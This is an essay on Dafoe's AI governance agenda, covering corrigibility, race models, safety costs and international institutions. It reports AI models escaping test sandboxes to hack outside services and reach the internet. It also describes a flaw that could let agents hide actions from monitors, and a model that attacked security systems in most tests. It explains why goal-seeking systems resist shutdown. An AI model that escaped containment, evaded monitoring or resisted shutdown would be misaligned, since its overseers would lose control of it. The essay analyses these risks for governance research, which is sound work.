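Corrigibility shows how technical these topics are. A system with a goal normally has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Everitt and colleagues describe three ways to address this. Designers can adjust the reward so that the system gains nothing by preventing a shutdown. They can build a system that acts as though a shutdown will never happen, so that it makes no plans to prevent one. Or they can leave the system uncertain about its goal, so that it treats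 a person reaching for the switch as evidence that being off is better. The last method depends on people being fairly rational, and a system that thinks its overseer is making a mistake may ignore a shutdown command.

The survey also shows how far the field had to go in 2018. Researchers had verified the behaviour of tiny neural networks, with 300 units in eight layers, and the survey calls this a breakthrough. An ordinary game-playing system could make about a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. These mistakes don't matter in a game, but a robot can't learn by making them.

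Dafoe changed the list he borrowed. He merged reliability with security and gave formal guarantees and limits on capability their own headings. He dropped safe learning, though the guarantees heading still includes a phrase about restricting how systems explore. The list became purely technical because he also dropped "societal consequences", under which Everitt and colleagues put the legal, economic, political and military effects of AI.

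The technical survey thus counts the politics of AI among the problems of AI safety and has a section on public policy, just as the governance agenda has a chapter on safety. Both surveys probably cover the neighbouring field because their readers needed to know about it. Including a topic is not enough to claim it for a field, since each field would then be part of the other.

### What safety costs

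The last part of the chapter is about the consequences of AI safety for governance. Dafoe asks for a "safety production function", meaning an account of how much safety developers get from various inputs. Plausible inputs include money, talent, computing power, evaluation time, workplace norms that encourage people to report risks, and limits on the deployed system, such as making it slower or less general. He also asks whether the effort has to come early or late in development, which matters a great deal.

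Dafoe argues that the world can probably manage without extreme measures if making a system safe reduces its performance only a little and a slightly better system brings only slightly more money or power. The governance problem becomes much harder if safety greatly reduces performance or if a small lead over rivals brings enormous rewards. Even a small loss of performance is hard to accept in a market where the best product takes nearly all the customers.

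Dafoe's scale of difficulty, which an early reader on an online forum singled out as a good way to put the question, sorts people's views by how much safety would cost in comparison with developing the system:

- **Easy:** modest effort, perhaps 1% to 10% of the development cost, reliably prevents catastrophe.
- **Medium:** safety costs perhaps 10% to 100% as much as the system itself, in money, time or whatever measure fits best.
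- **Hard or near impossible:** safety costs more than the system, possibly much more. He compares this to building a moon rocket without ever having done a test launch.
- **Unknown:** nobody can say yet.

He divides the medium level into four views about incentives. On the most hopeful view, companies already have enough incentive to be safe, because an unsafe system, like a bridge that falls down, is unprofitable. Others think that incentives are imperfect today but that a few accidents will improve them by provoking lawsuits, regulation and customer anger. A footnote adds that recoverable accidents must happen before an unrecoverable one. Some think that incentives will never be right but that humanity will muddle through, as it has so far with nuclear weapons. The pessimists expect the pursuit of profit and power, along with overconfidence, to outweigh safety. Their case is strongest if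 reckless development gives no warning, and if the problem would be manageable with two years' work on the finished system but nearly impossible without it.

This scale covers more than technical difficulty. The four medium views make the same assumptions about the engineering but different ones about companies and governments, so they call for different policies. A government that shares the optimists' view can mostly leave developers alone, while one that agrees with the pessimists may have to force them to slow down. Dafoe attaches these views only to the medium level, probably because developers seem likely to adopt cheap safety measures anyway and unlikely to adopt very expensive ones without drastic intervention. That reasoning is too simple for the easy level, since 10% of a very large budget is still a lot to spend on something customers may never notice.

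A made-up example shows why the differences matter. Suppose a company and its rival each need 12 months to build a system, and the rival is three months behind. The company can do the safety work only once its system exists, and that work takes the same share of time as of cost.

| Safety work, as a share of the build | Extra time | Leader ready | Rival ready if it skips the work | Rival ready if it does the same work |
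|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (easy) | 0.6 months | Month 12.6 | Month 15 | Month 15.6 |
| 50% (medium) | 6 months | Month 18 | Month 15 | Month 21 |
| 150% (hard) | 18 months | Month 30 | Month 15 | Month 33 |

Only the 5% case fits within the three-month lead. At 50%, a careful company launches three months after a careless rival, and at 150%, fifteen months after. The lead is used up at 25% of the build, which falls within the medium level, so a company that knew only that safety was "medium" couldn't tell whether it could be careful and still launch first.

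In the last column, the leader stays three months ahead however long the work takes. The leader would therefore keep its full advantage under an agreement that binds both companies, provided that each could check that the other was complying. Researchers have built formal models of such races, but this arithmetic is enough to show why Dafoe asks whether developers could agree on a safety policy and verify compliance.

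The result also depends on safety work having to wait until the system is finished. If the company could do half of the safety work in the 50% case during the build, it would need only three more months and would tie with the careless rival. If it could do all of it then, it would lose no time. How much of the work can be done early is therefore a very important question for policy, although only people who do safety work can answer it.

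Dafoe names four governance arrangements that could depend on the character of the safety problem: incentives and protections for whistleblowers, a voice for AI scientists in decisions, technical verification of some properties of systems, and explicit negotiations over a system's goals. He doesn't explain the connections, but some are easy to guess. Whistleblowers matter more if outsiders can't see that a company is cutting corners. Scientists need a say in decisions if nobody else can judge whether a system is ready. Negotiating over a system's goals would be pointless if nobody could tell what those goals were.

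### The cost of safety in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The test measured the models' ability to exploit security flaws. The incident looks like an accident of the "too clever" kind, and too large to call a toy case.

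OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking gave the company a second reason for caution. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

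In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

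Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, about 7% of a year. In the made-up example, they would use up less than a month of the leader's three-month lead, which falls within the easy level. But the 25 days don't include all the delays. OpenAI held back the largest run for longer than two weeks, and in August a significant number of other Astra workloads were still waiting for better security. It reported that the engineering had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The count may also overstate the progress lost during the pauses, because some work continued.

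OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, though the share varies a lot. Automated detectors look for suspicious activity inside the model as it runs, and pass anything worrying to more powerful systems that examine what the model did. On Dafoe's scale 20% would be medium, but his percentages refer to the full cost of development, and OpenAI's refers to one part of it. Monitoring is also only one of the company's three main safeguards, alongside alignment training and security. The estimate shows that at least one safeguard takes substantial computing power to run, but it isn't enough to place the whole problem on the scale.

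Astra's safeguards also illustrate the trade-off between safety and performance in an ordinary commercial product, since they make it safer but more annoying to use. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems, and expected more of this friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

It is harder to judge how much safety the company gained. In one of its tests, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This large improvement suggests that alignment training can make a real difference from one model to the next. But OpenAI designed the test itself, in response to an incident it already knew about, and the result alone can't distinguish a model that won't cheat from one that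 recognises the test.

The second pause is more discouraging. It came a few weeks after OpenAI announced stronger isolation between its models and the internet, while that work was still under way. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and in some cases escaped to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming. Separately, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. This fits Dafoe's warning that the failures nobody has thought of are among the worst, and it suggests that early estimates of how much safety requires will probably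 be too low.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. The second medium view predicts this kind of slowdown after an accident everyone can recover from. But Axios also reports that in February Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, rolled back a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, which looks more like what the pessimists predict. Two companies are too few to settle the argument over incentives, and nearly all the cost figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in seeming both careful and competitive.

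### Understanding safety work and doing it

Most of Dafoe's agenda consists of questions, often a dozen to a page, so it is easy to see what he wanted people to investigate. The two parts of the safety chapter that describe the problem and the field contain no questions. In them, he explains the five insights, lists the properties of a safe system and points to the technical papers. The questions begin in the part on implications for governance, where he writes that it is important to "understand the strategic parameters relevant to building safe AI systems".

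Dafoe asks how much must be given up for safety, when the work on it must be done, whether people will diagnose the problem correctly, and whether they can agree on a policy and check that others follow it. He never asks how to specify a system's values or how to make it accept correction, which alignment researchers would consider the central questions. His question about separating a machine's objectives from its capabilities comes closest to engineering, but he asks it because it matters to a political bargain.

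This is strong evidence against the literal reading, in which the chapter treats safety research as a branch of governance. It fits the footnote to the chapter's title, where Dafoe calls AI safety a distinct field, and the role of steel in the city analogy. He ends the chapter by naming places where people were already doing safety work, including DeepMind, OpenAI and his own institute in Oxford.

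Governance research isn't fully separate from technical safety research, because the safety production function has to be measured through experiments on real systems, such as the one behind OpenAI's figure for monitoring. A governance researcher who can't follow those experiments will have trouble telling an accurate estimate of the tradeoff from a convenient one. Under Dafoe's division of labour, governance researchers have to work out whether a company with a three-month lead would still adopt a better way to monitor a model, though they don't have to invent it.

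## Alignment in the clusters on AI politics and ideal governance

A company with a three-month lead will adopt a better way to monitor its models only if its rivals, its government and its customers make that feasible. Dafoe deals with these pressures in the cluster on AI politics, on pages 34 to 47 of the agenda, and then gives four pages to AI ideal governance. Neither cluster has a chapter on alignment, and the word appears only a few times, so it is fairly easy to see how he thought politics related to alignment.

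### The three parts of AI politics

Dafoe covers domestic politics, the international economy and international security. Alignment matters mostly in the last of these.

On domestic politics, Dafoe identifies six factors that help determine whether a government is liberal and democratic: who controls wealth, and the technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. Several of these favour the state, but some might favour citizens. For example, a voter could pledge to support a third-party candidate if 40% of other voters agree to do the same, and software could help them find each other and coordinate.

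Dafoe mentions alignment briefly here, suggesting that "aligned personal digital assistants" could strengthen democracy. An assistant that advises someone how to vote is good for democracy only if it serves that person's interests rather than those of the company that sold it or a government that pressures the company. He doesn't develop the suggestion further. He also thinks the questions about domestic politics matter less if AI with general human abilities arrives within ten years, presumably because the developments they concern wouldn't have time to unfold.

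The chapter on international political economy, the politics of producing and sharing wealth across borders, is largely about economic concentration. A company with a good AI service attracts customers, their data improves the service, and the better service attracts more customers. Dafoe thinks a few firms could end up with most of the profits, while other countries try to build their own national champions. Governments might also compete to offer companies the lowest taxes, just when they need money to retrain workers. He considers this chapter most useful while AI brings no strategic military advantage, because once it does, military competition would probably dominate.

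The chapter on international security starts with autonomous weapons, hacking and political influence campaigns. Dafoe then asks when a state might take control of AI research or close it off. In 2018 researchers published most of their basic work, and he thought that could change if governments came to see AI as a military asset or as catastrophically dangerous. He also saw a safety reason to take secrecy seriously, since leading developers should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading if close races are the most dangerous.

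### Caution and competition

Dafoe defines a technology race as a competition with large gains from being ahead. Competitors have strong reasons to sacrifice other things they value, such as safety, transparency or democracy, for a better chance of winning. Dafoe's main worry is that the gains from moving first will push them to be less cautious than they should be. He suggests that a high degree of caution before anyone deploys powerful AI may be close to necessary and sufficient for "AI safety and alignment".

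The claim that caution is necessary and sufficient is the agenda's most direct link between alignment and politics. It is easy to accept that caution is necessary, because a method for aligning a system doesn't help if the developer skips it to save a month. It is harder to accept that caution is sufficient, since it doesn't tell anyone how to align a system. Like Dafoe's claim that the right institutions are nearly sufficient, this one holds only if the engineering problem has a solution that patient people can find.

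A race could damage alignment work. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that developers might spend less on safety research and refuse delays for installing and testing controls. They might also have to give up control methods that make a system perform worse or that need a lot of computing power, as OpenAI's current monitoring does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

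Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would be self-defeating. A government would race to build superintelligence because it thinks the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But the same belief gives its rivals a strong reason to stop it, perhaps by force, and racing makes the winner more likely to lose control of the system. The argument should worry any government that shares these assumptions. It is less likely to persuade one that expects its rival to race regardless, since by staying out it would face the same dangers and also fall behind.

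### A model of the race

Dafoe cites one model of an AI race in three footnotes. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

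A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 1, the least capable team possible can tie with the most capable one by taking no precautions if the other takes every precaution. When μ is 10, cutting corners gives a team little advantage.

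Suppose that no team knows how capable it is, or how capable anyone else is. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Now let one of n teams cut its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability s, and a rival's success is worth e less than the team's own. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting when the gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives

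s = μ/(en)

or full safety if μ is at least as large as en. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for races in which each team knows its own capability, and for races in which everyone knows everyone's. They print curves instead of worked numbers, but their formulas give these risks of disaster at μ = 1:

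| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less enmity both reduce the risk in every column. Knowledge of capabilities increases it, which the paper describes as surprising, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 when enmity is at its maximum chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

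Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the weak teams are the ones taking risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

The most important feature of the model for alignment is that each team chooses its safety level without having to invent a safety method. Armstrong and colleagues write that other projects aim to design precautions for an AI with human-compatible values, but that they "won't go that far". Instead, they assume that a disaster becomes more likely when a team skimps on safety. The model therefore helps explain why a team might not use a safety method it already has, but it doesn't help with finding one.

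The result about information looks the least secure, because each team in the model chooses only once and can't make a deal with the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the same risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are probably compatible, because rivals who can't cooperate rush when they learn that one of them is close behind, while rivals who can agree to go slowly need to see that the other is doing so. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

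Dafoe also asked whether races are more dangerous when the leader has only a small margin. He pointed to a model by Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment was a simplified game, and people who run AI companies answer to boards, lawyers and engineers. But the result still weakens the case for secrecy, because protecting the leader's margin might let the leader relax while making its followers more reckless.

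### What a safety breakthrough buys

Dafoe later worked on a model of the safety-performance trade-off with Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Eoghan Stafford. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and explain it to every relevant company and government. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

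A breakthrough in AI safety can fail to make the public safer because of risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Suppose a company was willing to release a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A breakthrough cuts the risk of that system to 5%, but it also cuts the risk of a much stronger system from 20% to 10%. The company releases the stronger system, because it was already willing to accept a 10% risk and a rival will release one if it doesn't. The company ends up with a better product, while everyone else faces the same danger as before.

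Seat belts and bicycle helmets can make people take more risks, but this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. In an AI race, competition can cancel all of it. The main exception is a company that already builds the most powerful system it can, regardless of risk. It can't respond to a safety improvement by building a stronger system, so any improvement lowers the risk. Oddly, then, safety research helps most reliably when companies are reckless. If they are already somewhat careful, only large improvements are sure to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement can even increase the total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

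Technical alignment research is necessary but probably not enough by itself, because the same breakthrough could make the world much safer or no safer at all, depending on how companies compete.

Governments might be able to change how AI developers compete. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a paper coauthored with Trager and Emery-Xu, uses a model in which developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them beat rivals. The paper studies how the price of computing power affects spending on safety. If the effect is large enough, a government could influence safety by taxing or subsidizing computing, without knowing how to align AI systems.

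The number of competitors also matters. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which splitting the industry among more firms moves resources towards speed. This agrees with most of the results in *Racing to the Precipice*, but it is awkward for a government to act on, because merging the leading AI companies might slow the race but would also create the concentration of wealth and power that Dafoe worries about in his chapters on domestic politics and the economy.

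### Whether talk of a race can start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. Dafoe cites it in the agenda on the harmful effects of describing AI development as a race.

He had explained how this could happen in his interview with Wiblin and Harris. A government that sees no strategic value in AI may still start preparing for a race if it believes another government sees some, because it worries about how that government will act. The other government could then take these preparations as proof that a race has begun.

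Dafoe's example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which attracted enormous attention from the media and national security thinkers. Dafoe said Putin made the remark off the cuff on television while talking to students about their science projects. Putin also said that a race would be dangerous and that Russia would therefore give its AI capabilities away to the world, but this got much less coverage.

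The objection applies to Dafoe too, since he devotes two sections of the agenda to the race and asks what events might start one. He could reply that governments can't avoid a danger nobody describes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement that it aims for global leadership in AI. Careful language probably helps most before a race has started and is unlikely to do much once two governments have committed money and prestige to winning.

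### Six conditions for cooperation

Dafoe lists several ways to avoid a race or end one, from informal norms through agreements and treaties to permanent institutions. Norms can arise without anyone formally consenting, but they tend to be crude. Treaties can spell out what counts as cheating, but they take more cooperation to achieve. He then offers six conjectures about when countries will cooperate on transformative AI, and compares AI with other areas:

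| Cooperation is more likely when | How AI compared, in Dafoe's view in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement | Possibly better, if they come to see racing as an existential risk |
| They trust each other in other matters | Better, because China and the West got on relatively well compared with the rivals in other arms races |
| They agree on what compliance means | Worse |
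| Anyone can check compliance easily and quickly | Worse, though new technical methods might help |
| A side that keeps the agreement loses little if the other breaks it | Worse, though new technical methods might help |
| Neither side has much reason to cheat otherwise | Worse |

Alignment affects several of these conditions. Governments that believe a misaligned system could kill everyone have a strong interest in an agreement, while governments that think alignment is easy will mostly see an agreement as giving up an advantage. Their beliefs about how hard alignment is therefore affect whether they negotiate at all.

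Agreeing on what compliance means is also hard when nobody has a reliable test for alignment. Two governments could promise to deploy only aligned systems, but neither could check whether the other had kept its promise. They could instead limit the size of training runs, which would probably be easier to check, but a system trained within the limit might still be misaligned.

In discussing the risk of betrayal, Dafoe mentions "breakout time", roughly how long a cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage after breaking an agreement. Keeping the agreement is riskier if this takes six weeks than if it takes two years, because the other side has less time to find out and respond.

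Dafoe's optimism about trust between China and the West has held up least well. Eight years later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the two as the likely competitors.

### Four kinds of international body

An agreement also needs someone to run it. Dafoe describes four kinds of third-party institution, in order of increasing power:

- **A safety agency** sets standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. Dafoe thinks this is feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
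- **A verifying body**, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, also checks whether countries comply and authorises others to impose sanctions on those that don't.
- **An enforcing body** has enough power of its own to make countries cooperate.
- **A development authority** controls the dangerous technology itself. It would have a global monopoly on building the most strategic AI, sufficiently outside the control of the great powers.

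The last idea comes from the early nuclear age. The American Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan that followed it proposed international control of nuclear technology, but the plan failed. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe largely blames Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure, and he doesn't regard it as a clear test of whether binding international control of a dangerous technology can work.

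Dafoe does think that AI would be harder to control than nuclear energy. Nuclear energy is useful, but countries could do without it, whereas AI could transform every part of the economy. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report could also identify steps in nuclear production that a country had little reason to take unless it wanted a bomb, and inspectors could concentrate on those sites. But a powerful AI system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one as well. Papers collected in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also conclude that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI. They propose new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses, although Dafoe expected that line to be difficult to draw.

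A development authority would bring governance and alignment closer together than anything else in these clusters, because it would have to build the systems itself and its own engineers would need to solve alignment. Under the other three arrangements, companies and countries would still build the systems and do most of the alignment work. Dafoe's questions about the authority are still about the institution, namely how to reassure powerful countries, keep the body competent and well motivated, and stop it from sliding into tyranny.

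In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that, according to ANI. A company can let evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, but slowing down alone is much harder. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Later that month, these companies and several others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its racing model to the accord. The Associated Press described the accord as self-policing, so it does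 little to remove the temptation to cheat.

### Whose values a system should serve

In the third cluster, on ideal governance, Dafoe asks what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. He admits that it is the least developed cluster, in the agenda and among the people working on AI governance. It has a chapter on values, another on institutions, and a one-paragraph chapter called "Positive Visions". In the politics cluster, Dafoe promises that the ideal governance cluster will cover the desirable properties of a candidate "world hegemon", a single dominant power, but he never mentions one there.

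He had practical reasons for including the cluster. Countries may cooperate more readily if they share an appealing picture of what they would gain. Some bargains are also easier to make early, while nobody knows who will get rich from advanced AI. A person who might end up with either a fortune or nothing has good reason to agree that the winners will share, but she loses that reason once she knows she has the fortune.

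This cluster overlaps with alignment on the question of values, because people disagree about which goals a system should pursue. Dafoe asks what publics, cultural groups, AI researchers, elites, governments and corporations each want from AI, and how to mediate between them. An engineer who could give a machine any goal might still not know which one to choose.

Dafoe also doubts that people understand their own values well. He asks for principles that will "learn with us" over time and prevent large mistakes. A system built in 1800 to serve the values of Virginia's leading citizens and resist changes to them would have defended slavery effectively while being perfectly aligned with its makers.

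This is a political version of corrigibility. Alignment researchers ask how to make a system accept correction. Dafoe's question raises others that they can't answer from their own expertise, such as who should have the right to correct the system and what should happen when people disagree about whether it has made a mistake.

### AI safety among eleven policy aims

Dafoe draws on his paper with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn for a list of what good policy would aim at. They assume that machine superintelligence is coming and ask how this should change people's priorities, without choosing between political ideologies. Someone who cares a lot about economic equality and someone who barely cares about it can both ask whether superintelligence is a reason to care more than they do now. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach because they try to show which direction to move in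 from many starting points.

The agenda lists eleven aims from the paper. One is AI safety. Six others are rapid progress, the avoidance of turbulence, continuity, magnanimity, benefits for everyone, and "conditional stabilization", the ability to stabilize the world if a grave danger appears. The remaining four describe how people should make decisions: wisely, from first principles, with speed and resolve, and with room to adapt.

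Bostrom and colleagues suggest judging a long-term policy partly by how much effort, adjusted for quality, it would direct into AI safety. That effort includes basic research into methods of controlling AI, encouraging developers to use those methods, and creating conditions in which developers take care. A good policy would therefore produce more technical research, among other things. Policymakers need to know how much of this research is being done and how good it is, but Bostrom and colleagues don't tell researchers how to do it.

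Safety is on the same list as rapid progress, and people would disagree about how long to wait for better alignment even if every country cooperated perfectly. In the race models, developers hurry because they are competing, so less competition usually means more care. But people might also have good reasons of their own to hurry. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence could lead to technology that frees people from biological aging. A seventy-year-old would have a strong reason to want it soon, and might accept more risk than a twenty-year-old.

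### Security and autonomy

Dafoe thinks that two broad principles, security and autonomy, are crucial in the present world and that they conflict. Security includes AI safety and conditional stabilization, while autonomy includes freedom, continuity and national sovereignty.

Dafoe places alignment under security. He writes that protection from "non-aligned AI" may require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down quickly. He thinks several cooperating powers might be able to provide this protection, but he isn't sure.

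An authority that could shut down any AI project in the world would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. Dafoe wants institutions that resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority, and he lists protections that countries already use, such as free elections, independent courts, constitutional rights and federalism. He advises researchers to learn from political scientists and recruit them before trying to reinvent good government.

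The severity of the conflict between security and freedom depends partly on technical facts. Bostrom and colleagues consider a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once someone has invented it. Almost anybody might build one, so preventing it could require extreme surveillance. If only a few organisations could afford to build a dangerous AI system, inspectors would need to watch only those organisations, and if alignment turned out to be cheap and reliable, they might not need to watch them very closely. Dafoe asks which arrangements would provide security while infringing least on freedom, and political theorists can't answer that without knowing how hard alignment is.

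Dafoe never asks researchers in these two clusters to work out how to make a machine pursue the right goal, and the people he hoped to recruit suggest he didn't expect them to. For AI politics, he wanted experts in domestic politics, international relations and national security. For the work on values, he wanted scholars of ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion. He asked for expertise in AI only in the technical landscape cluster. In the clusters on politics and ideal governance, he treats alignment as an outcome that politics can undermine and as a question about whose values to serve.

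## Why the agenda drew the field so widely

Dafoe explained in the agenda, and in several talks and interviews, why the field had to be broad, but he never explained why he called it "AI governance", a name he had used for something much smaller only months before. Readers have to infer the reason from how his labels changed.

### From "strategy" to "governance"

In 2017, Dafoe spoke in Boston at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. AI researchers in the survey he had co-written gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and he named two broad ways to reduce that risk. One was AI safety, in which computer scientists and mathematicians help build systems that are unlikely to misbehave. The other was AI strategy, the subject of his talk.

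He discussed "AI governance" last among the big topics within strategy, after arms races, the military balance, and the worries of countries such as France and Saudi Arabia that have no Google or Amazon of their own. Under governance he asked how to govern the algorithms that courts use in sentencing, and what voting rules an organisation should follow when it decides how to test and deploy a superintelligence. These are questions about who decides and how. He placed alignment outside strategy, under the other way of reducing the risk.

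The name then began to cover more. By the time of Dafoe's interview with Wiblin and Harris, it had become the name of the third cluster. They probably recorded the interview some months before May 2018, since Dafoe mentions "2017 AI". The Stanford abstract from CISAC also used the name for that cluster, and used "the AI governance problem" for the whole subject.

For a while, "AI governance" meant both the whole field and the third research cluster within it, and the similar definitions of the two added to the confusion. On undated slides for a machine-learning workshop, Dafoe defines the whole problem as devising the global norms, policies and institutions that best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. Near the end of the slides, he describes the third cluster as the question of which global governance systems, including norms, policies and institutions, can best ensure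 the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. In August he renamed the third cluster "AI ideal governance", so "AI governance" could refer to the whole field.

| Occasion | Name for the whole subject | What "AI governance" meant |
|---|---|---|
| Boston talk, 2017 | AI strategy | One topic within strategy |
| Stanford abstract, January 2018 | The AI governance problem | The third cluster |
| Interview, published May 2018 | AI strategy, AI governance or AI politics | The third cluster, and sometimes the whole |
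| Agenda, August 2018 | AI governance | All three clusters |

The agenda most likely drew the field so widely because it used "governance" as broadly as "strategy" had been used. Dafoe never says this, but the agenda's contents fit the explanation well. They include nearly everything he discussed in Boston. Races, the military balance and economic rivalry appear under AI politics, voting rules under ideal governance, and forecasts of AI progress under the technical landscape.

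The institution's history fits too, as people were evidently still trying out names for one subject. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), Dafoe's Governance of AI Program developed out of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which Bostrom's group founded in 2015. The host in Boston introduced Dafoe's team as the "AI Politics and Policy Group". Dafoe's *Select Recorded Talks* also lists an undated Oxford talk called "The Global Politics of the AI Revolution: A Research Agenda".

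If the inference is right, it counts against the wide reading. In Boston, strategy and safety were separate categories that together covered the ways to reduce the risk. In the agenda's footnote on exclusive categories, Dafoe makes the same division but replaces "strategy" with "governance". "Governance" therefore covers what "strategy" had covered, which never included alignment.

The programme's mission also shows how a small change in wording can make the field look wider. As the Future of Life Institute quotes them, Bostrom and Dafoe gave the programme the task of examining the same five dimensions that the agenda lists, from the political to the ethical, of a successful transition to advanced AI. The agenda's definition reverses the order, so that the field studies the transition itself, with a focus on those dimensions. The institute published its article three days after the agenda,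 which doesn't establish which version came first. Dafoe seems to have treated the two as equivalent, although only the agenda's version suggests that alignment is included.

He explained why he preferred "governance" to "policy" in August 2018, when he appeared with Jessica Cussins, an AI policy specialist, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Artificial Intelligence*. He said policy often means what companies and governments deliberately decide, while governance also includes public opinion, unplanned norms, and other "latent processes" that affect how AI develops. He regarded regulation as a very small part of governance. His use of the word is much broader than "law", but all the examples he gave are social.

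### Four ways to lose the future

Part of the breadth comes from how Dafoe chose problems. He opened the Boston talk with the example of a research group that wants to reduce the harm from war and has to choose which wars to study. Most wars are fairly small civil wars, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths. If the group extrapolates from this pattern, most of the expected harm comes from wars larger than any so far, which would kill a billion people or more. So the group should study the rare, enormous wars.

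He then applied this reasoning to extinction. If a billion people lived sustainably on Earth for a billion years, and each life lasted a century, there would be 10,000 trillion lives. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing them is worth a great deal. He told the audience not to take the numbers too seriously, and the argument depends heavily on how much value someone gives to people who don't exist yet.

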